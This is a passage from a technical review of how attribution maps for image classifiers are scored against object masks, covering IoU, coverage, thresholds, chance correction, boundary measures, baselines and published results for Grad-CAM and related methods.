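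IoU also doesn't distinguish between missing part of the object and including background. A 10-pixel region entirely on the 20-pixel boat misses half of the boat, while a 40-pixel region that contains the whole boat is half background, but both have an IoU of 0.5. Someone checking whether a model uses a shortcut would care about the second error, so it makes sense to report coverage and spill alongside IoU.

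Coverage alone rewards highlighting too much, because highlighting the whole photograph gives a coverage of 1. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) recount in *Boundary IoU* that the PASCAL VOC segmentation contest scored masks by coverage in 2007. This favoured masks larger than the object, and the contest later switched to IoU.

Many datasets have only boxes, so researchers often draw the tightest box around the highlighted region and compare it with the dataset's box. This can overstate how well the region matches the object. For example, a thin diagonal line across a square object has the same box as the object but covers little of it. A common score, MaxBoxAcc, also counts each comparison only as a pass or a fail, with a pass requiring an IoU of at least 50%. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that IoUs of 49.9% and 1% both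 count as fails. On a collection of bird photographs, it reports a pass rate of 98.45%, which makes the task look solved, but an IoU of 73.12%.

### How the threshold changes the score

Turning a map into a highlighted region requires choosing a cutoff. The table gives the scores of an invented map of the 100-pixel photograph at four cutoffs. The last column gives the approximate IoU for the same number of pixels scattered at random.

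| Pixels highlighted | Pixels on the boat | Coverage | Spill | IoU | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The cuts at 20 and 40 pixels have the same IoU, though the first region misses much of the boat and the second is mostly background.

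Researchers often set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the map's maximum, which keeps a small area of a sharply peaked map and a large area of a flat one. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) studied methods that locate objects using a model trained only on image labels, and found that the best threshold varied greatly between datasets and between networks. Some of these methods spread the map over more of the object, which can raise the score at a fixed threshold without improving it at the best threshold.

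Cutting every map at the same number of pixels makes the regions equal in size, but it limits the scores for some objects. If the region has 20 pixels and the object has 60, the IoU can't exceed 0.33.

Threshold-free measures try every cut. Let $R_q$ be the region formed by the top-scoring share $q$ of all pixels. Rashid and colleagues use two such measures:

$$\text{max-IoU} = \max_{q}\, \text{IoU}(R_q, O), \qquad \text{AU-IoU} = \int_0^1 \text{IoU}(R_q, O)\, dq$$

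For the map in the table, max-IoU is 0.43 if no other cut does better. AU-IoU, the area under the IoU curve, is about 0.32. Max-IoU measures how well the map matches the object at the best cut, but finding that cut requires knowing where the object is, which is information a user explaining a new photograph doesn't have.

The third threshold-free measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is one minus spill and recall is coverage. Going from the strictest cut to the loosest, software multiplies the precision at each cut by the increase in coverage since the last one, and adds up the results:

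$$\text{area} = \sum_l (1 - \text{spill}_l)(\text{coverage}_l - \text{coverage}_{l-1})$$

With the four cuts in the table, this is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.1, or about 0.61. A perfect map scores 1 and a random map scores about 0.2, the boat's share of the image.

That chance level depends on the outline. In *Utilizing Segment Anything Model for Assessing Localization of Grad-CAM in Medical Imaging*, Kellener, Ngo and colleagues (2023) compared the same Grad-CAM maps of blood cells with hand-drawn boxes and with SAM's masks. The average area was 0.30 for the boxes and 0.22 for the masks. They attribute the difference to the masks being stricter, but a mask also covers fewer pixels than its box, which lowers the score a random map would get.

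### Correcting for chance

Max-IoU and AU-IoU also depend on object size. Highlighting the entire photograph gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, so every map has a max-IoU of at least 0.2 for the small boat and 0.8 for the large one.

AU-IoU depends on the size of the object. If the object covers a share $a$ of the image and the highlighted region covers a share $q$, a random map has an IoU of about $aq/(a + q - aq)$. For a perfect map, the IoU rises as $q/a$ until the region fills the object and then falls as $a/q$, so the area under its curve is $a/2 + a\ln(1/a)$.

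| Object's share of the image | AU-IoU of a random map | AU-IoU of a perfect map |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A random map of an object that covers 80% of the image gets a slightly higher AU-IoU than a perfect map of an object that covers 20%. If one dataset contains larger objects than another, its average AU-IoU can therefore be higher even if its maps are worse.

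Kuroki and Yamasaki correct for this by rescaling each score between the random and the perfect value for the same mask:

$$\text{NRA} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{low}}}$$

NRA stands for normalized region accuracy, and AUC here is the same area as AU-IoU. The example map's 0.32 becomes (0.32 − 0.15)/(0.42 − 0.15), or about 0.63, so the map is 63% of the way from random to perfect. For an object covering 60% of the image, the same 0.32 would be worse than chance, so the NRA would be negative.

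A similar correction works at a single cut. For the 20-pixel region, random scattering gives an IoU of 0.11 and a perfect match gives 1, so the region's IoU of 0.43 becomes (0.43 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11), or 0.36.

### Do the edges follow the object's edges?

IoU is a weak measure of how well a region matches the edges of a large object. Suppose a region stops one pixel short of a square object's edge on every side. If the object measures 10 by 10 pixels, the region measures 8 by 8 and the IoU is 64/100, or 0.64. If the object measures 100 by 100, the same one-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.96, because the object's area grows with the square of its width while the length of its boundary grows only in proportion to its width.

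Boundary IoU, which Cheng and colleagues introduced, leaves out the deep interior. Let $O_d$ and $R_d$ be the bands of pixels within distance $d$ of each outline. The measure keeps the parts of these bands that lie inside their own masks and calculates the IoU of what remains:

$$\text{Boundary IoU} = \frac{|(O_d \cap O) \cap (R_d \cap R)|}{|(O_d \cap O) \cup (R_d \cap R)|}$$

With a band 5 pixels wide, the 100-by-100 square scores 0.67, and the 10-by-10 square still scores 0.64 because the band covers all of it. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when two people outlined the same objects. The ordinary IoU between their outlines was 0.97 for a fridge and 0.81 for a much smaller wing, though the outlines disagreed by a similar distance. Boundary IoU was 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

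The width of the band determines how much error the measure tolerates. Cheng and colleagues chose 2% of the image's diagonal, about 15 pixels on average, for two collections of everyday photographs. At that width, the median score between two expert annotators was above 0.9, so differences as small as those between annotators lower the score only slightly.

Boundary IoU can miss errors in an object's interior. If the object is a disc and the region is a ring with the same outer edge and a thickness of exactly $d$, the score is perfect although the middle is missing. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend taking the lower of ordinary IoU and Boundary IoU. In their experiments on segmentation models, Boundary IoU was lower than or equal to ordinary IoU in 99.9% of cases. Attribution maps may produce rings more often than segmentation models do, since gradient maps tend to highlight edges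 and leave the interior empty.

Boundary recall asks how much of the object's outline the region's outline finds. *Uniform Information Segmentation* (2016) counts a pixel on the true outline as found if the other outline passes within 2 pixels of it. If $\partial O$ and $\partial R$ are the two outlines and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, then

$$\text{boundary recall} = \frac{|\{p \in \partial O : \text{distance}(p, \partial R) \le \epsilon\}|}{|\partial O|}$$

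A speckled region with edges everywhere would score well by this formula. In *Superpixel Anything*, Walther, Giraud and Clément (2025) warn that reporting recall alone favours noisy outlines. The remedy is to also report boundary precision, the share of the region's outline that lies near the true one. *SUPERVISE* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026) combines the two as the square root of their product. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, the combined score is 0.3.

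Boundary measures are a poor test of coarse maps. A 224-by-224 image has a diagonal of about 317 pixels, so a 2% band is about 6 pixels wide, much narrower than the 16-pixel cells of a typical Grad-CAM map. A low boundary score may therefore show only that the grid is coarse. If a segmenter drew the region's edges, a high boundary score mostly reflects the quality of the segmenter.

### Do the segments follow the objects?

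When an explanation scores whole segments, researchers can check in advance whether those segments respect the objects in the image. Undersegmentation error measures how far segments leak across object boundaries. *SEEDS* (2013) gives the standard formula, where $g_i$ are the true regions, including the background, and $s_k$ are the segments:

$$\text{UE} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{k:\, s_k \cap g_i \neq \emptyset} |s_k \setminus g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

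For each true region, the formula takes every segment that touches it and counts that segment's pixels outside the region. This makes it very sensitive to small errors. Suppose one segment contains the 20-pixel boat and one pixel of background, and another contains the remaining 79 pixels. The first segment touches both regions, so the formula counts its background pixel for the boat and its 20 boat pixels for the background. The error is 21/100. If that segment contained five background pixels, the error would be 25/100, so the first wrong pixel adds 21/100 and the next four together add only 4/100.

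According to *SEEDS*, this formula ranks a plain rectangular grid above SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm. Researchers have tried several fixes, including one described in *Superpixels* (2016) that ignores an overlap smaller than 5% of the segment. *Evaluation Framework of Superpixel Methods with a Global Regularity Measure* (2019) lists several competing definitions, so two published values may not be comparable.

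Achievable segmentation accuracy is a simpler alternative. It assigns each segment to the true region it overlaps most, then measures the share of pixels assigned to the right region. The two examples score 0.99 and 0.95, consistent with their numbers of wrong pixels. Walther and colleagues found that this accuracy equals one minus half of a corrected undersegmentation error, so reporting both is unnecessary.

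Having more segments makes it easier to score well, and if every pixel were its own segment, the accuracy would be perfect. Walther and colleagues therefore compare algorithms at the number of segments actually produced, rather than the number requested. In their example, two algorithms were each asked for 350 segments but produced 356 and 427, so a comparison at the requested number would favour the second. Comparisons of SAM's masks with superpixels should also account for the number of segments each produces.

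### When there is no target object

Sometimes nobody knows which object the evidence should be on. A researcher looking for unknown shortcuts might ask whether the highlighted region matches any coherent segment at all. The natural score is the best IoU over all the segments $S_k$ in the image:

$$\text{best match} = \max_k\, \text{IoU}(R, S_k)$$

The best of many scores is higher than a typical one even when the region is meaningless, and the gap is larger for compact regions than for scattered pixels. Suppose the 100-pixel photograph measures 10 by 10, the boat is a rectangle of 4 by 5 pixels, and the highlighted region is a rectangle of the same shape. Software places the region at random, and any part that extends past one edge of the photograph wraps around to the opposite edge. The average overlap is 4 pixels, the same as for scattered pixels. However, the overlap is 12 pixels or more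 in 11 of the 100 possible positions, while scattered pixels reach 12 less than once in 100,000 attempts. An overlap of 12 pixels gives an IoU of 0.43, so that score is much less surprising for a compact region than for scattered pixels.

Suppose the photograph contains four separate segments of that shape. A region of 20 pixels can't share 12 pixels with each of two segments, so we can add the probabilities for the four segments, and a randomly placed region reaches an IoU of 0.43 with one of them 44% of the time. With SAM's hundred or so masks, we can't simply add the probabilities because many of the masks overlap, but there are many more masks that the region could match by chance.

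A comparison in *CE-FAM* suggests how large the effect is, though it picks the best of several regions for one mask instead of the best of several masks. The method finds the regions that a classifier associates with named concepts such as "hair" or "green". When Kuroki and Yamasaki tested it on a ResNet-50, the average NRA was 0.239 for the candidate region that the method ranked first and 0.361 for whichever of its top four candidates had the highest NRA. The averages for two competing methods also rose by about half, from 0.220 to 0.334 and from 0.180 to 0.278. Some of the gain may be real, since the best region may not be the one ranked first, but a user without the true mask couldn't tell which region was best.

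A fair comparison keeps the region's size and shape and changes only its position:

1. Calculate the best match for the region in its real position.
2. Shift or rotate the region at random and find the best match again, using all the same masks.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the moved region scores at least as high as the real one.

If 9 of 199 moved copies score at least as high as the region in its real position, the real position ranks in the top 10 of 200, or the top 5%. The copies are compared with the same masks, so picking the best-matching mask inflates their scores in the same way.

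Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so a map that always highlights the middle could match objects better than its shifted copies do, even if it doesn't depend on the photograph. Researchers can check for this by leaving the region in place and comparing it with the masks of other photographs.

The threshold also affects which segment matches best. An IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so a region can closely match only segments of about its own size. Suppose an ear covers 5% of a photograph, the head 20% and the whole cat 60%, and the map fades gradually outwards from the ear. Keeping the top 5% of pixels may select the ear, the top 20% the head, and the top 60% the cat. A finding that the classifier's evidence matches the head would then depend partly on the threshold. Reporting the best match at several thresholds would make this visible.

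Coverage and spill can't replace IoU here, because the smallest mask inside the region always has a coverage of 1 and a mask of the entire scene always has a spill of 0.

### Four maps to compare against

A high score may come from something other than the explained model, even after correcting for chance. Researchers can check this by calculating the same score for maps that contain no information about what the model has learned.

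A *random map* gives every pixel an arbitrary score. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), a random map had an accuracy close to zero at every cut in the stricter pointing game. A random map is a weak baseline because its scores are scattered, while real maps tend to be smooth. A shifted copy of the real map is a stronger baseline.

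A *centred blob* ignores the photograph and scores the middle highest. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that always pointing at the centre does surprisingly well in the pointing game. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, this approach scored 69.5% on Pascal VOC, higher than one of the attribution methods, and 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. On the same paper's harder set of images, where the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present, it scored 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO.

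The blob is also a useful baseline for measures of overlap. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reports that the blob's area under the precision-recall curve was 55.9% on bird photographs, compared with an average of 70.8% for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. We learn more about CAM from this 14.9-point gap than from the 70.8% alone. The blob's width doesn't affect its score, because the measure depends only on how the pixels rank.

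An *edge detector* marks places where brightness or colour changes sharply. Its output depends on the photograph but not on the classifier or the label, which makes it the most relevant control for boundary recall. In a photograph of a boat against a plain sky, nearly all the edges belong to the boat, so an edge detector could also do well in the pointing game. Its IoU and boundary scores would also quantify the resemblance that Adebayo and colleagues saw between edge detector output and Guided Backpropagation's maps.

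A *map from a randomised model* is the closest control of the four, because it keeps any bias from the attribution method or the network's design. The randomisation test described for prompted masks also works here, with the object's outline as the reference. If the trained classifier's maps average an IoU of 0.43 and maps from several randomised copies average 0.40, training accounts for very little of the match.

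## How well do attribution maps match objects in practice?

Published IoU scores for Grad-CAM range from 0.16 to 0.70, with both extremes from the same collection of bird photographs. A reader who saw only one of these scores could conclude either that Grad-CAM misses the object or that it finds most of it. The score depends on the explained model, the reference mask and the threshold, so it means little unless all three are known.

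### Nine explainers on one classifier

Somani and Prasad, who used a fused map to prompt SAM 2, also compared nine attribution methods on the same unmodified ResNet-50 classifier, trained on ImageNet. They used three collections: CUB-200-2011 (11,788 photographs of birds), Pascal VOC 2012 (1,450 photographs of everyday objects) and USIS10K (10,632 underwater scenes). They took the outlines supplied with each collection as reference masks and described the threshold only as "suitable".

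Several of the methods are related to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM weight the feature maps differently, and FasterScore-CAM saves time by skipping the less important maps. VarGrad combines gradients from many noisy copies of the photograph.

| Method | Birds | Pascal VOC | Underwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
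| FasterScore-CAM | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| VarGrad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sliding grey patch | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Fused map | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Fusing maps helped on birds and everyday objects, but on underwater photographs the fused map scored 19 points below Grad-CAM++. The sliding patch went from one of the weaker methods to the second best. So the ranking of the methods depends partly on the photographs, even with the same classifier.

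A map can have a low IoU even when the evidence it highlights is on the object. KernelSHAP has the lowest IoU on underwater images, at 0.29, but it scored 0.90 on them in a test of whether the map's peak lies on the object. Its regions are blocky and often include background, so they can be centred on the object without matching its outline.

The methods also disagreed with one another. On Pascal VOC, the IoU between Grad-CAM's region and LIME's was often below 0.4. The IoU can be low even when both regions lie on the object. If one method highlights the front half of a boat and the other highlights the back half, each region has an IoU of 0.5 with the boat, but their IoU with each other is 0. Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that an explanation is correct. This seems right, since related methods can share the same fault.

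### A coverage lower than the IoU

Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average on Pascal VOC, which is hard to reconcile with the IoU of 0.70 in their table. For the same region and object, IoU can't exceed coverage, because IoU divides the overlap by the area of their union, while coverage divides it by the area of the object alone. If the maps, masks and threshold were the same, an average coverage of 60% would therefore limit the average IoU to 0.60.

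The IoU compares the maps with hand-drawn outlines, while the coverage compares them with masks from SAM 2. If Grad-CAM's region lies entirely inside both, an IoU of 0.70 means that the region is 70% as large as the hand-drawn object, and a coverage of 55% means that it is 55% as large as SAM 2's mask. SAM 2's mask would then have to be 0.70/0.55, or 1.27, times as large as the hand-drawn object. The threshold may also have differed, since Somani and Prasad mention a version of Grad-CAM with a threshold chosen to enlarge the region.

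The bigger problem with the coverage figures is that the attribution maps supplied the prompts for SAM 2's masks, so the reference depends on the map it is supposed to test. If a map wrongly highlights the lawn beside a dog, its prompts land there and SAM 2 may outline the lawn. The map then gets high coverage and low spill even though it missed the dog. A map that highlights only the dog's head gets nearly complete coverage if SAM 2 returns the head, but low coverage if SAM 2 returns the whole dog.

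An independent reference mask needs a prompt that doesn't come from the attribution map. Researchers could give the segmenter a hand-drawn box, or give SAM 3 the word "dog", and finalize the mask before they make any attribution maps.

### The same explainer in other experiments

Other researchers have measured much lower scores for Grad-CAM on the same collections. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to explain DenseNet121, another convolutional classifier, on a subset of Pascal VOC 2012. They set each map's threshold with Otsu's method, which finds the cut that best separates high scores from low ones. Grad-CAM's IoU with the hand-drawn outlines was 0.39, compared with the 0.70 that Somani and Prasad measured.

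Wall and colleagues' Winsor-CAM combines Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer and limits the influence of layers with extreme values. It scored 0.47, but they chose the best strictness for that limit, the method's main setting, separately for each photograph to show the most the method could achieve. Someone without the object's outline would have to choose the setting by eye.

The gap is wider on birds. In *Attention Lattice Adapter*, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) used the masks supplied with CUB-200-2011 and a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.161, Score-CAM 0.160 and Integrated Gradients 0.038. Somani and Prasad's scores for the same methods were 0.70, 0.56 and 0.66, respectively.

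Some of the difference probably comes from the classifier, because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. This explanation is less convincing for the 17-fold difference in Integrated Gradients, which needs only a gradient. Integrated Gradients highlights scattered dots with gaps between them, and an IoU of 0.66 requires a region that covers at least 66% of the object.

SAM 2 may have completed all the regions in Somani and Prasad's table before they were scored, as seems likely for the fused map. That would explain how the Integrated Gradients region could fill a bird, and why Grad-CAM's IoU is higher than its coverage. But this is a guess, because the paper describes plain thresholded maps.

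Hirano and colleagues also raised the IoU by changing the classifier. They trained an added module to produce the map as part of the classification, and froze its weights every other epoch to keep the highlighted regions from becoming too small. On birds, their best model scored 53.2 points higher than the existing methods. But their classifier uses the map to make its prediction, so the gain doesn't show that their method is better at locating the evidence used by the original classifier.

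### Malaria cells and the size of the reference

Kellener and colleagues made an early attempt to use SAM for this kind of test. They trained MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, to tell whether a blood smear contained malaria-infected cells, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. They then made Grad-CAM maps for 886 infected smears. SAM drew a mask of each infected cell from a hand-drawn box, so the masks didn't depend on Grad-CAM.

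Besides the precision-recall area, Kellener and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve. This is roughly the probability that a random pixel on an infected cell scores higher than a random pixel elsewhere.

| Measure | SAM masks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area, average | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Precision-recall area, median | 0.175 | 0.264 |
| ROC area, average | 0.785 | 0.783 |
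| ROC area, median | 0.921 | 0.916 |

The precision-recall area is about a quarter lower with masks than with boxes, and most of that drop could be because masks cover less area. If each infected cell is a circle that just fits inside its box, it fills $\pi/4$, or about 79%, of the box. Replacing boxes with masks would therefore lower a random map's score by about 21%.

A real map would lose as much if it were too coarse to separate the cell from the corners of its box. At every threshold, only 79% of the highlighted pixels inside the box would be inside the cell, while coverage would stay the same. The average area would fall from 0.298 to 0.234, a drop about five-sixths as large as the one Kellener and colleagues measured.

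The ROC areas support this reading. A random map scores 0.5 regardless of the object's size, and the averages for masks and boxes are nearly identical, so Grad-CAM ranked the pixels about equally well against either reference.

The task also gives little reason to expect high coverage. The classifier only had to decide whether a smear contained any infected cells, and one is enough. If a smear has ten infected cells and the classifier relies on only one, a correct map would leave most of the reference uncovered.

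Very large masks raise the score, even for a map that highlights the whole image. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) tests attention maps from a model that generates images from brain activity. Each map belongs to a brain region that responds to faces, bodies, words or scenes. The paper thresholds the maps at 50% and compares them with masks from SAM 3. The maps for faces, bodies and words matched the masks much better than a baseline that highlights the whole image. For scenes, the baseline scored high because SAM 3's masks covered most of the picture.

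### Spectral Integrated Gradients against SAM 2

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SAM 2 to test a new version of Integrated Gradients. The standard method starts with a black image and fades in the whole photograph at once. The spectral version separates the difference between the two images into components and adds the largest first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. This reduces the noisy gradients that texture can cause.

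Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet photographs with three classifiers, ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3. They kept the "top 15% attribution mass" of each map and measured its IoU with SAM 2's masks. They also ran the pointing game and compared each map's highlighted area with ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes. The table gives averages over the three classifiers for six of the methods. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred photograph, Adversarial Gradient Integration starts from images altered to fool the classifier, and SAMP searches for a path that concentrates the credit on few pixels.

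| Method | IoU with SAM 2 masks | Pointing game | IoU with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.232 | 0.669 | 0.492 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.217 | 0.648 | 0.484 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.197 | 0.584 | 0.481 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.194 | 0.581 | 0.497 |
| SAMP | 0.183 | 0.532 | 0.362 |
| Gradient times input | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.482 |

The spectral version came first with every classifier, both on SAM 2's masks and in the pointing game, but some of its leads were tiny. With VGG16, all ten pointing scores are multiples of 1/362, which suggests the test used 362 photographs. If so, the spectral version beat Blur Integrated Gradients by one photograph. Its average lead over plain Integrated Gradients is more convincing, at 8.6 points.

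On the boxes, the paper's table ranks the spectral version first with ResNet18, second with InceptionV3 and third with VGG16. The paper's text describes a stronger result, with the spectral version best for two classifiers and second best for VGG16.

The paper doesn't explain how the SAM 2 masks were prompted or chosen, so it isn't clear what the SAM 2 scores measure. It calls the masks "class-agnostic pseudo-masks", meaning SAM 2 didn't use the label. A photograph of a dog on a sofa could yield masks for the dog, its head, the sofa and a cushion. Choosing the largest mask might test the maps against the sofa. Choosing the mask that best matches each map would raise every score, and could test different methods against different objects.

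The 15% cut could also mean either keeping 15% of the pixels or keeping the highest-scoring pixels that together hold 15% of the attribution. The first reading fits the scores better, because the second usually gives a much smaller region, which could hardly reach an IoU of 0.23 with a typical object.

On that reading, the cut limits scores for large objects. For an object that fills 40% of the photograph, the highest possible IoU is 0.375, and randomly scattered pixels would score about 0.12. A score of 0.23 is therefore better than it looks, but how much better depends on mask sizes.

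### ShapBPT against hand-drawn masks

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT in seven experiments by comparing its attribution maps with masks from the datasets. They measured the overlap with max-IoU and AU-IoU, which need no fixed threshold. The explained models included ResNet-50, two vision transformers, an object detector and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. For ImageNet, they kept only photographs in which the masked object matched the classifier's top label.

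ShapBPT ranked at or near the top on both measures across the experiments. With ResNet-50, only Grad-CAM reached similar IoU scores. Rashid and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's maps are blurrier and that the scores don't seem to reflect this. Both measures depend only on how the pixels rank, so a map that fades gradually into the background can get the same score as one with a sharp edge.

In a smaller experiment on 100 photographs, Rashid and colleagues isolated the effect of the regions by removing one term at a time from the rule that decides which regions to merge. They kept the ResNet-50, the masks and the number of model runs the same. Without the colour term, max-IoU fell by 24.4% and AU-IoU by 12.6%. Without the perimeter term, the falls were 3.8% and 2.7%. Regions that follow colour boundaries therefore make the maps match objects better, regardless of their effect on faithfulness.

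Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may not use the whole masked object, but argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because every method is scored against the same masks. I don't think that follows, because if a classifier relies on water to recognise boats, a method that tends to draw complete objects will score higher than one that correctly highlights the water. Their artificial model avoids this problem because the mask is the evidence it uses. ShapBPT still beats rectangles on that model, so its advantage doesn't come only from a mismatch between masks and evidence.

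### Brain tumours and a threshold chosen from the answer

The lowest scores against hand-drawn masks on a convolutional classifier come from brain scans. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of InceptionResNetV2, which sorted scans into three tumour types with 96% accuracy. Against the masks supplied with the dataset, Grad-CAM++ had an average IoU of 0.259, Grad-CAM 0.157 and Score-CAM 0.155.

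These scores are low even though two aspects of the experiment should have raised them. First, the network had been trained using the tumour masks. It had one output that classified the tumour and another that outlined it, and both used the same internal features. Nguezet and colleagues computed the maps from the classification output alone, but the shared features had been trained to locate tumours.

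Second, they used the correct mask to choose the threshold. For each scan and method, they tried every percentile from 70 to 97 and kept the one with the highest Dice score, an overlap measure that ranks regions in the same order as IoU. They then removed specks smaller than 50 pixels and filled small gaps. The scores are therefore close to the best these maps could achieve within that range. A fixed threshold would probably have done worse, since the best percentile varied from 71 (keeping 29% of the image) to 96 (keeping 4%).

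Nguezet and colleagues match the thresholded region to a brain atlas and give the list of affected areas to a language model, which writes a report. A new patient would have no correct mask, so the system would need another way to choose the threshold, and a different threshold could change the list of areas.

These scores are lower than those for birds or boats partly because the targets are smaller. A random region the same size as the target has an IoU of about 0.03 with a tumour that fills 5% of a scan, but 0.33 with a bird that fills half of a photograph. Even a score of 0.157 is therefore well above chance for a tumour of that size.

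### Separating the explainer from the set-up

A difference in score can be attributed to the explainer only if the classifier, images, masks and threshold rule stay the same. Spectral Integrated Gradients' 3.5-point lead over plain Integrated Gradients on SAM 2's masks meets this condition, as does Grad-CAM++'s 10-point lead over Grad-CAM on brain scans. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.70 to 0.39 on Pascal VOC is larger than either lead, but it can't be due to the explainer because both scores are for Grad-CAM.

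The ranking of closely related methods is more consistent across datasets than their scores. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM beat Score-CAM, on all three of Somani and Prasad's datasets and on the brain scans. But Grad-CAM++ led Grad-CAM by 1 point on Pascal VOC and by 19 points on the underwater images.

The reference can also change how the methods rank. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Adversarial Gradient Integration had the highest average of the ten methods on boxes but came sixth on SAM 2's masks. The choice of reference also reversed a comparison between classifiers. For all ten methods, VGG16's maps matched SAM 2's masks better than ResNet18's did, but matched the boxes worse.

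## Does a good match with an object show that the explanation is right?

A classifier may recognise boats by the boat itself or by the water around it, and an attribution map may or may not correctly show which one it uses. Overlap with the boat's outline depends only on where the highlighted region lies, so a correct explanation and a wrong one can get the same score.

### Four cases

Suppose a boat fills 20 of a photograph's 100 pixels, most of the rest is water, and the highlighted region always has 20 pixels.

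| The classifier uses | The map highlights | Faithful? | IoU with the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boat | 16 boat pixels, 4 water pixels | yes | 0.67 |
| the boat | 2 boat pixels, 18 water pixels | no | 0.05 |
| the water | 2 boat pixels, 18 water pixels | yes | 0.05 |
| the water | 16 boat pixels, 4 water pixels | no | 0.67 |

The faithful map of the water classifier gets the same bad score as a broken map of the boat classifier. A method that always traced the object, regardless of what the classifier did, would score 0.67 on both classifiers, even though its map of the water classifier would be wrong.

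A high score is stronger evidence that a model uses an object when the method rarely highlights objects that the model ignores. Suppose 80 of 100 boat classifiers use the boat, and a method gives a high IoU for 90% of those 80 and 60% of the other 20. Then 72 + 12 = 84 classifiers get high scores, and 72 of them (86%) use the boat. A high score therefore raises the probability that a classifier uses the boat only from 80% to 86%. If the method gave a high IoU for only 5% of the classifiers that ignore the boat, a high score would raise the probability to 99% (72 of 73).

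*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* tests for this kind of error with the scene classifier described earlier, which learned to name scenes that had objects pasted into them. Removing the object raised the classifier's confidence in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, so the objects weren't helping it. In a separate test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding the dog left a model's output almost unchanged. Grad-CAM and plain gradients performed best. In over 80% of the images, most of the other methods gave the region much more attribution after the dog was added. The dog stood out clearly in the maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so those maps would match a mask of the dog well even though the dog had almost no effect on the output.

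The researchers also trained ten scene classifiers. In the first classifier's training images, a dog appeared in one type of scene, in the second's it appeared in two, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears in every type of scene doesn't help a classifier tell the scenes apart. Grad-CAM gave the dog less attribution as it became less informative, while Guided Backpropagation kept showing its edges.

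### Grading the explainer

People use match scores to judge the attribution method, diagnose the explained model, or predict whether the map will help its users. Each use requires an assumption that we can't check with the score.

Grading an explanation method by how well its highlighted regions match an object assumes that the model uses the object. IoU also assumes that the model uses the whole object. If a classifier needs only the sail to recognize a sailboat, a faithful map would leave out the hull, which would lower its IoU. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object to tests such as the pointing game for this reason. Training annotations show where the object is, but that is only part of the truth about what a model uses.

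Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured how far models rely on objects without using attribution maps. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, then added random noise either to the object or to the background. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar{a}$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

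$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A model with 60% accuracy under object noise and 90% under background noise scores $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, which means it depends more on the object than on the background.

Most models depended more on objects than on backgrounds on average, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, noise in the background often hurt the models more than noise on the ship. (Standard vision transformers were an exception and relied mainly on the object in every class.) Backgrounds usually have more pixels than objects, which could make their noise more harmful, so Moayeri and colleagues also corrected for area and found similar results. So for many of these models, grading an attribution method by its overlap with ships would lower its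 score for correctly highlighting the background.

### Diagnosing the model

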